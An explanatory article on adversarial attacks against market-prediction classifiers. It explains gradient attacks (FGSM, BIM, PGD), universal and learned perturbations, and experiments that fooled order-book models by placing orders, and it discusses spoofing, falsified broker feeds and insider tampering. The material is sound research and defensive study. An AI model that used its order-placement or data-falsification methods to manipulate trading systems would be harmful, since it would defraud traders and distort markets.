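# Adversarial examples in financial time-series classifiers, and why they are hard to defend against

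## What is an adversarial example, and what does a market classifier take as input?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output or one that person has chosen. The best-known examples are photographs. Changing each pixel by an amount too small to see will often make an image classifier mislabel a picture it had classified correctly. The method requires only a model that takes in numbers and whose output changes when those numbers change, so it also applies to the models that traders train to predict which way a price will move.

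A financial time-series classifier takes in a stretch of recent market data and labels the next move as up, down or, in many versions, no change. A forecaster predicts a number instead, such as tomorrow's price. Under attack, a forecaster's error grows gradually, while a classifier's label either changes or stays the same, so a result for one does not automatically hold for the other.

### From market data to a label

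Take daily prices first. The return on a day is the price change as a fraction of the previous price,

rₜ = (pₜ − pₜ₋₁) / pₜ₋₁

so a share that goes from 100 to 101 has a return of 1%. (Some researchers prefer the log-return, ln(pₜ / pₜ₋₁), which is almost the same number for small moves and has the convenience that it adds up over days.) Price levels wander over the years while returns mostly stay in a similar range, which makes returns the easier thing to learn from. The most recent returns, in order, form a window. In the definitions of Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, a series is an ordered set of T real numbers, and the classifier is a function that turns those T numbers into one probability per label. The label with the highest probability is the prediction.

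Much of the research uses far finer-grained data from the limit order book, an exchange's list of waiting buy and sell orders by price and size. The buy orders are called bids and the sell orders are called asks. The mid-price is halfway between the highest bid and the lowest ask. No order can trade at the mid-price, but it serves as "the price" when a single number is needed.

Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2018), in *DeepLOB*, built a neural network on order-book data. They recorded each state of the book as 40 numbers, the price and volume at ten levels on each side, and stacked the 100 most recent states into one input of 4,000 numbers. In their London Stock Exchange data the book changed every 0.192 seconds on average, so one input covers about 19 seconds of trading. They rescaled each stock's numbers by the mean and standard deviation of the previous five days, so a "small" change to an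 input is small in standard deviations rather than in pence. Newer models take similar inputs. Those in *Event History Over Scale* (2026) take up to 128 recent order-book events, and the main model in *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling* (2026) takes 512 order messages.

The label also has to be chosen. Comparing the current mid-price with the mid-price k steps later produces very noisy labels, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so for the London data they compared averages instead. Let m₋ be the mean of the previous k mid-prices and m₊ the mean of the next k. The label is "up" if (m₊ − m₋) / m₋ exceeds a threshold α, "down" if it falls below −α, and "stationary" otherwise.

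The researcher chooses the threshold, which determines how many windows count as flat. *UQ-LOB* (2026) sets it at a quarter of a standard deviation of the log-return. *Exploring Microstructural Dynamics in Cryptocurrency Limit Order Books* (2025) tunes it until the three labels are about equally common. The paper also mentions the option of dropping the flat label, though the model might then mistake minor fluctuations for real moves. A window close to the threshold can therefore have different labels in different papers, even without an attack.

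*TensorLOB* (2026) notes that order-book data are also noisy and non-stationary (their statistical behaviour changes over time). The predictable part of the series is small relative to the unpredictable part (a low signal-to-noise ratio), so scores are modest. The 512-message model has a balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates on the three labels) of 47.2%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

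Directional accuracy, the simpler measure, is the percentage of windows for which the model predicts the direction correctly. It is misleading when one label is more common than the others. If a stock rises on 540 days out of 1,000, a model that outputs "up" every day is right 54% of the time without having learned anything. For this reason, *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* (2026) reports accuracy against a baseline that always picks the most common label.

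The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) handles the problem in one number. Count the up days that the model predicts as up (TP), the down days it predicts as down (TN), the down days it predicts as up (FP) and the up days it predicts as down (FN). Then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)]

A perfect model has an MCC of 1, a perfectly wrong one has −1, and a model whose output is unrelated to the truth has 0. The always-up model also scores 0 (the formula gives 0/0, which is set to 0 by convention). A model that correctly predicts 300 of the 540 up days and 250 of the 460 down days has an accuracy of 55%, only one percentage point higher than the always-up model, but its MCC is about 0.10.

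### How an attacker finds the change

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. Researchers demonstrated them against linear spam filters in 2004, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong label.

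Most later work poses the problem the other way round: fix the size of the change, and look for the one that does the most damage. Write x for the input window, y for its label, θ for the model's parameters and δ for the change, or perturbation. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is large when the model gives label y a low probability; usually it is minus the logarithm of that probability. The attacker's problem is then

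maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on fixed data, whereas the attacker keeps θ fixed and changes the data to raise the loss. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of that change.

The bars around δ denote its size, for which two measures are common. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number in the input, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If four returns each change by 0.05, the L∞ norm is 0.05 and the L2 norm is 0.10. If only one of them changes, by 0.10, both norms are 0.10. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every number a little, and an L2 budget also lets the attacker concentrate the change on the few numbers that most affect the classifier's output.

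Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the cheapest way of spending an L∞ budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each number in the input, how fast the loss rises as that number rises, and one backward pass through the network yields the whole list. The attacker then moves every number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

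x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here is one step with invented numbers. A logistic regression multiplies each of four daily returns, in percent, by a weight and adds the products to get a score z. It then gives "up" the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The true label is "up" and the budget is 0.05 percentage points.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return (%) | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
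| Weight | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sign of the gradient | − | − | + | − |
| Altered return (%) | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Before the attack, the score is 0.20 − 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.05, which makes "up" 51.2% likely. Because the true label is "up", the loss rises as the score falls, so the step lowers the returns with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. The new score is −0.075, which lowers the probability of "up" to 48.1% and changes the prediction to "down". Hardly anyone who looked at the two rows of returns would see a meaningful difference between them.

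No return moved by more than 0.05, but the score moved by 0.05 × (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.125 because all four changes pushed it in the same direction. If the attacker had picked the four signs at random, only 4 of the 16 possible patterns would have flipped the label. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the score moves by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε, provided the weights do not shrink as inputs are added.

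For logistic regression this single step is exactly the worst case within the budget. For a deep network it is only an approximation, since the gradient at x describes the loss well only near x, and one long stride can go astray. The remedy is to take short strides and look again after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method (BIM):

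x′₀ = x, x′ₙ₊₁ = clip[ x′ₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′ₙ, y)) ]

Here α is the size of each short step, and "clip" moves any number that is more than ε from its original value back to the ε limit.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaces the clipping with a general projection Π, which moves a point that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it:

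xₙ₊₁ = Π[ xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₙ, y)) ]

With an L∞ budget, projection is the same as clipping, so BIM and PGD take identical steps. In practice, BIM starts from the original input, whereas Mądry and colleagues ran PGD repeatedly from random points inside the budget. For individual test images, they tried 100,000 starts each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients will not do much better than PGD, which helps explain why researchers rely on PGD as a test. None of these methods is certain to produce a misclassification, as Kurakin and colleagues say of their own, and a failed attack does not show that no adversarial example exists.

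Ismail Fawaz and colleagues adapted FGSM and BIM to time series and found that both reduced a network's accuracy. In a live market, an attacker can't see the correct label y, as they could for a photograph, because it is a price move that has not happened yet. The attacker must instead use either the label the model currently outputs, as Ismail Fawaz and colleagues did in their experiments, or a label they want the model to output.

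Clean accuracy is the share of correct predictions on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on inputs altered by the strongest attack within the budget. When a model predicts the market, its accuracy under attack depends on whether the attacker knows the future. Suppose a two-label model has a clean accuracy of 52%, and an attacker can flip any prediction. If the attacker doesn't know the future and flips them all, the model is right 48% of the time. A researcher who runs the test in hindsight knows every true label, flips only the correct predictions, and reports a robust accuracy of zero.

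### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, wants and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the gradient directly. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data and any defence in place. Researchers call an attack designed around a known defence an adaptive attack. Few real attackers would know this much, but NIST studies the case because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face.

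In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the model's parameters. The attacker can send the model many inputs and estimate the gradient from the outputs; according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, compute an attack on it, and rely on transfer, which means that an attack computed on one model also works against another. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports success rates of 96.19% and 88.94% against models hosted by Amazon and Google, after 800 queries to train the substitute. The substitute can be a different kind of model from its target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regressions both served as substitutes for every type of model in the study except decision trees. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026),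 a survey of attacks on financial AI, lists transfer as a separate category because it offers a way to attack proprietary systems such as trading agents.

As for what the attacker wants, an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack aims at a particular label t, and the attacker moves the input so as to lower the loss for t. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the FGSM version, which differs from the untargeted one in a minus sign and a letter:

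x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks disappears when the only labels are "up" and "down". With a third label, "no change", it can affect trades. If the correct label is "up", a trader may do nothing when the model outputs "no change" but sell when it outputs "down". The targeted fooling rate is the share of altered inputs that receive the label the attacker wants.

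All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation is one fixed change, computed in advance, that fools a model on most inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) required such a change v to stay within a size limit and to alter the model's label on at least a stated share of inputs. They built v by going through a set of images in turn. Whenever the current v failed on an image, they added the smallest extra change that would push that image over the decision boundary, then projected v back inside the limit. With an L∞ limit, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of unseen images, depending on the network. An order book can change several times a second, so somebody attacking a market feed would benefit from having v already computed.

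### The same problem as a training method

Mądry and colleagues also put the attacker's maximisation inside the ordinary training problem, which gives the standard statement of adversarial training:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over the data. The inner part finds the perturbation of each input that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer part finds the parameters that keep the resulting loss low. In practice, the person training the model takes a batch of inputs, runs a few steps of PGD on each, and updates θ on the altered inputs with their original labels, repeating this until training ends. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a version that needed less computation, with a single FGSM step for the inner part and equal weight on the clean and altered inputs.

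## Do attacks devised for images fool time-series classifiers?

Attacks devised for images mostly fool time-series classifiers too, with very little adaptation. It is harder to decide what counts as a small change to a curve. The measures of size that suit images can allow changes that anyone would notice and rule out changes that nobody would.

### Two image attacks on 85 datasets

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran the first large test on the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled series that is the standard benchmark for time-series classification. Its 85 datasets included heartbeats, engine noise, household electricity use and spectrographs of food. For each dataset, they trained a residual network (ResNet), which slides short filters along a series to pick out local shapes, and attacked the test series. The attacks could change each reading by up to ε = 0.1, a value they chose following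 the papers on images.

On average, accuracy fell by 43.2% under FGSM and by 56.89% under BIM. The paper does not state whether these are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. On spectrographs of Spanish and French ham, for example, BIM cut the network's accuracy from 80% to 21%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Only one dataset resisted both attacks. It was the smallest in the archive, and the network classified just 30% of it correctly before the attacks.

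Short series were harder to attack. The electricity-demand series from Italy have only 24 readings each, and both attacks needed a budget of at least 0.3 to have much effect on them. That fits the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the damage grows with the number of inputs. But length isn't the only factor. Accuracy fell by 57.9% under FGSM and 70.2% under BIM on engine-noise series of 500 readings, but by only 38.4% and 57% on kitchen-appliance series of 720 readings.

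Three of the six most resistant datasets were simulated. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that these datasets resisted attack because people had designed them with visibly different classes, and a change too small to see could not erase the difference. If they are right, market data should be among the least resistant, since nobody designed rising windows to look different from falling ones.

The attacks also transferred to a second design, a fully convolutional network (FCN). Series altered to fool the ResNet cut the FCN's accuracy by 38.2% with FGSM and 42.8% with BIM. Both networks had learned from the same training set, which helps the attacker. Someone attacking a trading firm could often buy the same market data but would still have to guess the firm's choice of inputs, labels and dates.

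### Attacking a classifier that has no gradient

Many time-series classifiers are not neural networks. A long-standing favourite is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new series the label of the most similar training series. A small change to the input usually leaves the label the same, and when the label does change, it switches abruptly, so FGSM has no gradient to use.

Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, got round this with a surrogate model, much like the substitutes that attackers train against image services. They recorded the outputs of the nearest-neighbour classifier (the "teacher") on a set of series, then trained a small neural network (the "student") to reproduce them. The student does have a gradient, so they could use it to train a third network, a generator that takes in a series and the student's gradient and outputs an altered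 series. The generator's loss grows with the size of the alteration and shrinks as the student's output moves towards the label the attacker wants. Finally, they tested whether the altered series also fooled the teacher. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the teacher's labels and none of its training data.

The attacks produced adversarial examples for all 42 UCR datasets tested, which contain sensor and medical recordings. This result is weaker than it sounds because one example was enough for a dataset to count. On the Trace dataset, three of the four attacks produced no examples with the default target label. With a different target, the four attacks produced 9, 3, 1 and 37 examples.

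Karim and colleagues conclude that the FCN is more prone to attack than the nearest-neighbour classifier, but their counts support this only for white-box attacks. On the engine-noise dataset FordA, they found 796 adversarial examples for the FCN when they could use its gradient. Without that access, they found 103 for the FCN and 249 for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Giving the attacker extra information about the nearest-neighbour classifier made almost no difference (247 examples), since the attack still had to go through a student model. A firm that chose the nearest-neighbour classifier to deny attackers a gradient would have gained little on this dataset.

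The alterations were also fairly large. Karim and colleagues penalised larger changes but set no fixed limit on them, and on FordA the mean squared change was at least 0.09 in every attack. That is about 0.3 per reading, three times what Ismail Fawaz and colleagues allowed, if both used the data on the archive's own scale.

### What counts as a small change to a curve?

With a budget ε of 0.1, an attacker could raise four consecutive readings by 0.1 each, or move them alternately up and down by 0.1. Both changes have an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.2. On a heartbeat trace, the uniform shift would probably go unnoticed, but the alternating one would make a smooth curve jagged. FGSM readily produces jagged changes because it moves every reading by the full ε, and the sign of the gradient can switch from one reading to the next.

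Norms can also overstate a change in timing. If a pulse of height 3 arrives one step early, two readings change by 3 each and the L2 norm of the change is 4.2, although a doctor would call it the same pulse. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023) shows a similar pair of heart traces that look alike but are far apart in the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). It also shows two curves that are both at an L∞ distance of 2.88 from a third, though one of them looks much further away.

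#### Penalising jagged changes

Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, studied perturbations that are smooth. *Fre-CW* (2025), a paper on attacking forecasters, describes their method as BIM with a smoothness penalty, and *SWAP* (2023) gives the form of the penalty. In outline, the attacker looks for the change r that minimises

ℓ(x + r) + a·‖r‖₂ + b·Σ |rₜ₊₁ − rₜ|

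The first term falls as the classifier moves away from its original label. The second keeps the change small, and the third adds up the jumps in the change from one time step to the next. These jumps add up to 0.6 for the alternating change above and to zero for the raised line, so a large b makes the attack more likely to produce raised lines and gentle bends. The weights a and b set how much effectiveness the attacker gives up to make the change harder to notice.

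A smoothness penalty works for heartbeat recordings, but it can backfire on returns. Raising four daily returns by 0.1 percentage points each leaves the final price about 0.4% higher, and the gap persists, so anyone comparing the two price charts can see it. Alternately raising and lowering the returns by the same amount leaves the final price almost unchanged, and the added jaggedness is hard to spot because returns are already jagged. The penalty favours changes that are smooth in the model's input series, so when that input is returns, it favours changes that make prices drift.

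Wang and colleagues propose a measure that would rank the alternating change and the raised line in the opposite order. Their Wasserstein distance measures how much "mass" must move along the time axis, and how far, to turn one series into another. For univariate series, it is the sum of the absolute gaps between the two running totals. The running total of log-returns is the log-price, so on returns this sum measures how far apart the two price paths are. It is 0.2 for the alternating change and 1.0 for the raised line. They tested the measure only on heart recordings.

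#### Letting the time axis stretch

Dynamic time warping (DTW) deals with the early pulse by allowing one reading to match several readings of the other series. Let X be the original series and Z the altered one. For every pair of positions (i, j), compute the lowest total cost of matching the first i readings of X to the first j readings of Z:

C(i, j) = d(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) + min{ C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) }

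Here d measures how much two readings differ, for instance by their squared difference. The minimum has three options because the matching can advance along X, along Z, or along both. The entry in the last corner is the DTW distance.

Let X = (0, 0, 3, 0) and Z = (0, 2, 0, 0), so that the pulse in Z comes one step earlier and is one unit lower than the pulse in X. The table shows C, with the route that has the lowest total in bold.

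| | Z₁ = 0 | Z₂ = 2 | Z₃ = 0 | Z₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | **0** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| X₂ = 0 | **0** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| X₃ = 3 | 9 | **1** | 10 | 13 |
| X₄ = 0 | 9 | 5 | **1** | **1** |

The route matches the two opening zeros in X to the single opening zero in Z, then the peak in X to the peak in Z, which adds 1 to the total, and then the last zero in X to the two closing zeros in Z. The DTW distance is therefore 1. The diagonal route matches each reading in X to the reading in Z at the same moment, and its total is 0 + 4 + 9 + 0 = 13, which is the squared L2 distance.

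The DTW distance between two series can never exceed their squared L2 distance, because DTW uses the alignment with the smallest total squared difference, and one permitted alignment is the diagonal, whose total is the squared L2 distance. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) applies this to attacks. Every series within a squared L2 distance δ of the original is also within a DTW distance δ, but so are many series farther away in L2 distance, which a defender who has prepared only for L2 attacks has not seen.

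Searching that larger set is slow because the route with the smallest total distance changes whenever the attacker changes the series, so it has to be found again at every step. Belkhouja and colleagues instead draw one route at random at the start and keep it fixed. The total distance along any route is at least the DTW distance, so keeping that total below δ also keeps the DTW distance below δ. They avoid routes that stray into the corners of the table, because these match one reading to too many others and produce series that look nothing like the original. They can also subtract a multiple of the L2 distance from the quantity they minimise, which steers the result away from the changes an L2 defence is designed for.

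With full access to the model, the DTW-based attack had a targeted fooling rate of 100% on the paper's five highlighted datasets, which record heartbeats and body movements. It also worked in most cases against models trained on FGSM or PGD examples. Part of the reason is that the same bound δ permits more perturbations under DTW than under L2.

Their strongest evidence against L2 comes from WISDM, a set of motion recordings. Some WISDM series from different classes are within an L2 distance of 2 of each other, but FGSM and PGD needed a budget of at least 2 to fool the model on more than 70% of the series. A change that large could turn a recording of one activity into a recording of another, in which case the new label would be correct.

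It is doubtful that DTW suits market data, because it would assign almost no distance to a small shift in time. A heartbeat that comes a fraction of a second early is still the same heartbeat, but a price jump that reaches a trading model one step early is different information, and may be the only information worth having at the speed of an order book.

#### Keeping the statistics fixed

*Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) takes a third approach, requiring the altered series to keep summary statistics such as the mean and variance close to those of the original. It lets the attacker apply a polynomial to the readings, the simplest case being to add a perturbation. It also derives a robustness certificate for the same framework.

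An attacker who must preserve the mean and variance can still reorder the whole window. In the earlier logistic-regression example, the four daily returns were 0.40, −0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, and the model gave "up" a probability of 51.2%. Swapping the last two days leaves the mean, variance and total return unchanged, but lowers the score from 0.05 to −0.25 and the probability of "up" to 43.8%. The swap changes each of those two returns by 0.30, six times the L∞ budget in that example. To prevent such reordering, the list of protected features would have to include some that depend on order, such as the correlation between one day's return and the next.

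Researchers have kept proposing alternatives. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) confines the change to the short stretch of the series that best separates the classes. Researchers have not settled on a single measure, so percentages from different papers are hard to compare.

### Foundation models and learned attacks

Newer forecasting models, called foundation models, are pretrained on large collections of series from many fields, and users apply them to new data without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready*, attacked six of them. None of the six was a classifier, and the eight datasets covered energy, road traffic, cloud computing, weather, births and sales, but not finance.

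The attacker could alter the most recent 25% to 100% of the 128 input readings. The change to each reading was limited to between 0.25 and 1 times the variance of the input. This is an odd way to set a limit, because variance is in squared units, so the limit's size relative to the data depends on the data's scale. For a series with a variance of one, the largest limit allows each altered reading to change by a full standard deviation, ten times the 0.1 limit inspired by image papers.

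The table shows the rise in forecast error as a multiple of the error on clean data (1 means the error doubled). Each range covers the eight datasets, after averaging over the budgets. SimBA, unlike PGD, needs only the model's outputs. It tries a step in a random direction, keeps it if the error grows, and otherwise tries the opposite step.

| Model | Rise under PGD | Rise under SimBA |
|---|---|---|
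| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |

Only TimesFM's error rose to as much as about 50 times the original. Among the other three models that PGD could attack, the largest increase was 163%. PGD does not suit Chronos and TabPFN-TS because they sort values into bins, which blocks the gradient.

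PGD barely affected TimeMoE on some datasets, yet SimBA, a cruder attack, did more damage than PGD on all eight. Zhang and colleagues think that the model's gating, which routes inputs to different sub-networks, may disrupt the gradient. Such apparent robustness is called gradient masking, where the gradients mislead the attack but adversarial examples still exist.

When the attacker could change half the readings, lengthening the input from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold, even though longer inputs improved forecasts on clean data. The forecasts were most sensitive to the most recent readings. This would help an attacker on a live feed, who can alter only readings that have not yet arrived.

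The most recent work on classifiers, *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026), aims to speed up the attack by training a generator network G to turn a series into a perturbation in one pass. Training holds the target classifier fixed and adjusts G until the altered input x + ε·tanh(G(x)) receives the opposite label. The tanh function keeps each change between −ε and ε and passes a usable gradient back to G. The attack itself replaces tanh with the sign function, so that every reading moves by the full ε.

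They tested three two-label UCR datasets (power use, hand movements and strawberry spectrographs) against three types of network, with ε between 0.3 and 0.4. BIM, which they call iterative FGSM, changed the most predictions in six of the nine combinations, and a version of GENADA did in the other three. GENADA's figures are the best that any of several generators achieved, so the comparison slightly favours it.

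Testing with only one attack can make a fragile model look robust. Against one network on the hand-movement data, single-step FGSM changed 6.4% of predictions, while BIM changed 98.9%. Against a recurrent network on the power data, BIM changed 11.3% and the iterative GENADA changed 67.4%.

Baronov and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, but this is true only after training. The standard version needs the target's gradients throughout training. A distilled version needs them once, to compute a set of BIM perturbations that the generator then learns to copy. The attack would appeal to someone targeting a market feed because all the slow computation happens in advance, as with a universal perturbation, yet the perturbation still adapts to each window.

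### From heartbeats to prices

The same mechanism applies to market classifiers, but the percentages don't carry over. An attack that lowered the ham classifier's accuracy by three points would count as a failure, but the same drop would erase the entire advantage over guessing of a market model that is right 53% of the time. A model's low confidence doesn't necessarily make it easier to flip. In a logistic regression, the smallest L∞ budget that flips the label is the absolute score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.05 / 2.5 = 0.02 percentage points in the four-day example. Halving every weight also halves the score, so the model becomes less confident but the budget stays at 0.02. Measuring how fragile market models are requires testing them directly.

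The labels also differ in kind. Altering a Robusta bean's spectrograph doesn't change the type of bean, so the experimenter knows the original label is still correct. The label of a market window is a later price move. Falsifying a data feed doesn't affect that move unless someone trades on the false data, but placing real orders to alter the input can change the price and therefore the correct label.

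Whether a person would notice the change matters less than it does for images, because nobody inspects 4,000 order-book numbers by eye several times a second. For a trading model, the perturbation budget has to be based on what an attacker could falsify without setting off an automatic check, or could afford to trade.

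## Who could tamper with a trading model's inputs, and what have experiments shown?

An attacker could change a trading model's inputs by placing real orders, falsifying the data that reaches a trader, or compromising the software that runs the model. Experiments have fooled classifiers with fairly small orders and tiny price changes, but they all used recorded data rather than a live market, and several of their assumptions favour the attacker.

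### Three ways to reach the input

The order book is public, so anyone with a trading account can change the inputs of every model that follows it. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* that an exchange passes on an order exactly as the trader placed it, whereas an altered road sign may not work as intended once a camera has photographed it. The attacker needs enough capital to back the orders. If one fills, the attacker is left with an unwanted trade and loses money if the price moves the wrong way. The attacker also can't target a single victim, because everyone, including regulators, sees the same book.

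Human traders have long done something similar by spoofing, which means placing orders to fake supply or demand, often intending to cancel them before they fill. Goldblum and colleagues call such orders naive, hand-crafted adversarial perturbations, and note that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing illegal in the United States. An article they cite on the ban concerns commodities markets, while their own experiments use shares. Their attack also differs from typical spoofing because its simulated orders stay in the book until they fill. But they warn that optimised orders may be harder to detect than a human spoofer's.

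*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) considers falsified data instead. An intruder could intercept and alter the prices a broker sends to one trading program. A dishonest broker could alter the prices it sends to all its customers, or an honest broker could pass on prices that somebody else had altered. Falsifying data ties up no capital in orders, but the attacker has to break into a connection or control a broker, and risks prosecution for fraud or hacking. The true prices still exist elsewhere, so a trader who compares two brokers' data could notice the mismatch. To profit, the attacker also needs a position that gains when the victim trades.

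The software that runs the model is a third target. Luszczynski (*Targeted Manipulation*, 2025) points out that someone who can change the files that pass data to a model can alter the input after it has cleared any filter. They can also use the model's own gradients, which turns a black-box attack into a white-box one. The attacker needs access to the victim's machine or a job on the team that builds the software. If the developers publish a digital fingerprint of the files, checking it would reveal an outsider's changes but not an insider's, which would already be in the fingerprinted version. Luszczynski sees code review as the only clear remedy for an insider's changes.

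An attacker with that much control has little need for adversarial examples, because they could change the model's output directly. The main reason to alter the input instead is concealment, since the model and everything after it keep working normally. The size of the perturbation matters mainly when an attacker places orders or falsifies a data feed.

### Fooling an order-book classifier with real orders

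Goldblum and colleagues tested order placement on Nasdaq records for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. They used one month of data per stock and only the first hour of each trading day, which is the busiest. Their classifiers take one minute of data and predict whether the price will rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next ten seconds.

The input is a single series, the size-weighted average (SWA) of the ten best prices on each side of the book:

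SWA = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the number of shares waiting at price pᵢ. There is one snapshot every hundredth of a second, so a window contains 6,000 of these averages.

An attacker can move this average without changing the best price on either side. Suppose the book holds orders to buy 1,000 shares at $9.00 and sell 1,000 at $9.01, so the SWA is $9.005. Offering another 100 shares at $9.01 raises the SWA by 0.024 cents. Offering them at $9.10 raises it by 0.45 cents, nineteen times as much, and nobody will buy at $9.10 while cheaper shares are available. This is probably why the orders cluster at the outer edges of the book in one attack that Goldblum and colleagues show. A spoofer might also put orders there.

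An order stays in the book after the snapshot in which it first appears, so the researchers' simulation adds it to every later snapshot that includes its price until a trade takes place at that price. The simulation then treats the order as filled. Gradients can pass through this step, so the attacker can calculate how an order placed early in the minute affects the rest of the window.

The attack resembles PGD, except that order sizes must be whole numbers of shares and the budget is in dollars. Goldblum and colleagues capped the capital needed to fill every order at $100,000, but the expected cost averaged under $1 per attack before fees, because few orders filled within a minute and prices rose about as often as they fell.

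The table shows the results for a linear classifier, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, a plain neural network) and a long short-term memory network (LSTM, which reads the series step by step). The changes are in percentage points, and the capital is the average across successful attacks. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Stock | Model | Clean accuracy | Change, random orders | Change, attack | Capital for attack |
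|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.66% | −0.27 | −18.00 | $26,808 |
| Ford | MLP | 36.56% | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.40% | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 |
| GE | Linear | 36.41% | −1.38 | −16.88 | $34,513 |
| GE | MLP | 36.87% | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 |
| GE | LSTM | 35.65% | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.15% | +3.32 | −5.17 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | MLP | 35.69% | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 |
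| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.11% | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 |

About $24,000 of well-chosen orders lowered the Ford MLP's accuracy by 29 points, while random orders worth over $2 million lowered it by 3. The chosen orders amounted to 0.4% of the shares in the order book.

The smaller numbers in the table are less reliable. Random orders improved the linear Nvidia model by 3.3 points, which suggests that a change of about three points means little. The clean accuracies are uncertain too. Goldblum and colleagues give a standard error of about half a point, which treats their 10,000 test windows as independent. But the windows all come from four hours of trading, which contain only 1,440 separate ten-second periods to predict. That would put the standard error at about 1.3 points or more, and the linear models for Ford and Nvidia would then be barely distinguishable from guessing. These uncertainties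 are far too small to explain a loss of 29 points.

The attacker also knew the correct labels. In effect, the attack flipped about 80% of the Ford MLP's correct predictions and left the wrong ones unchanged. If an attacker without this knowledge flipped 80% of all predictions, choosing between the other two labels at random, some wrong predictions would become right and accuracy would be about 33%. The trader would lose the model's small advantage, but the model would not become reliably wrong.

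Nvidia was hard to attack. Its shares cost about $180 each, compared with about $9 for Ford, and its trading volume was roughly a fifth as large. Each added share therefore moves the SWA by a larger step, and rounding to whole shares removes most of the fine adjustments that a gradient attack makes. Goldblum and colleagues think that models of expensive, thinly traded shares may be more robust, at least when they take the SWA as input.

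#### Orders chosen in advance

Goldblum and colleagues do not consider this first attack a real security threat, because the attacker would have to know the future label, see the end of the minute before placing orders at the start of it, and have the victim's parameters. The researchers therefore also computed universal perturbations. Each is a fixed schedule of orders, with set times within the minute and set distances from the best price, designed to make the model predict one chosen label. The attacker computes the schedule from past data, without needing to know the correct label.

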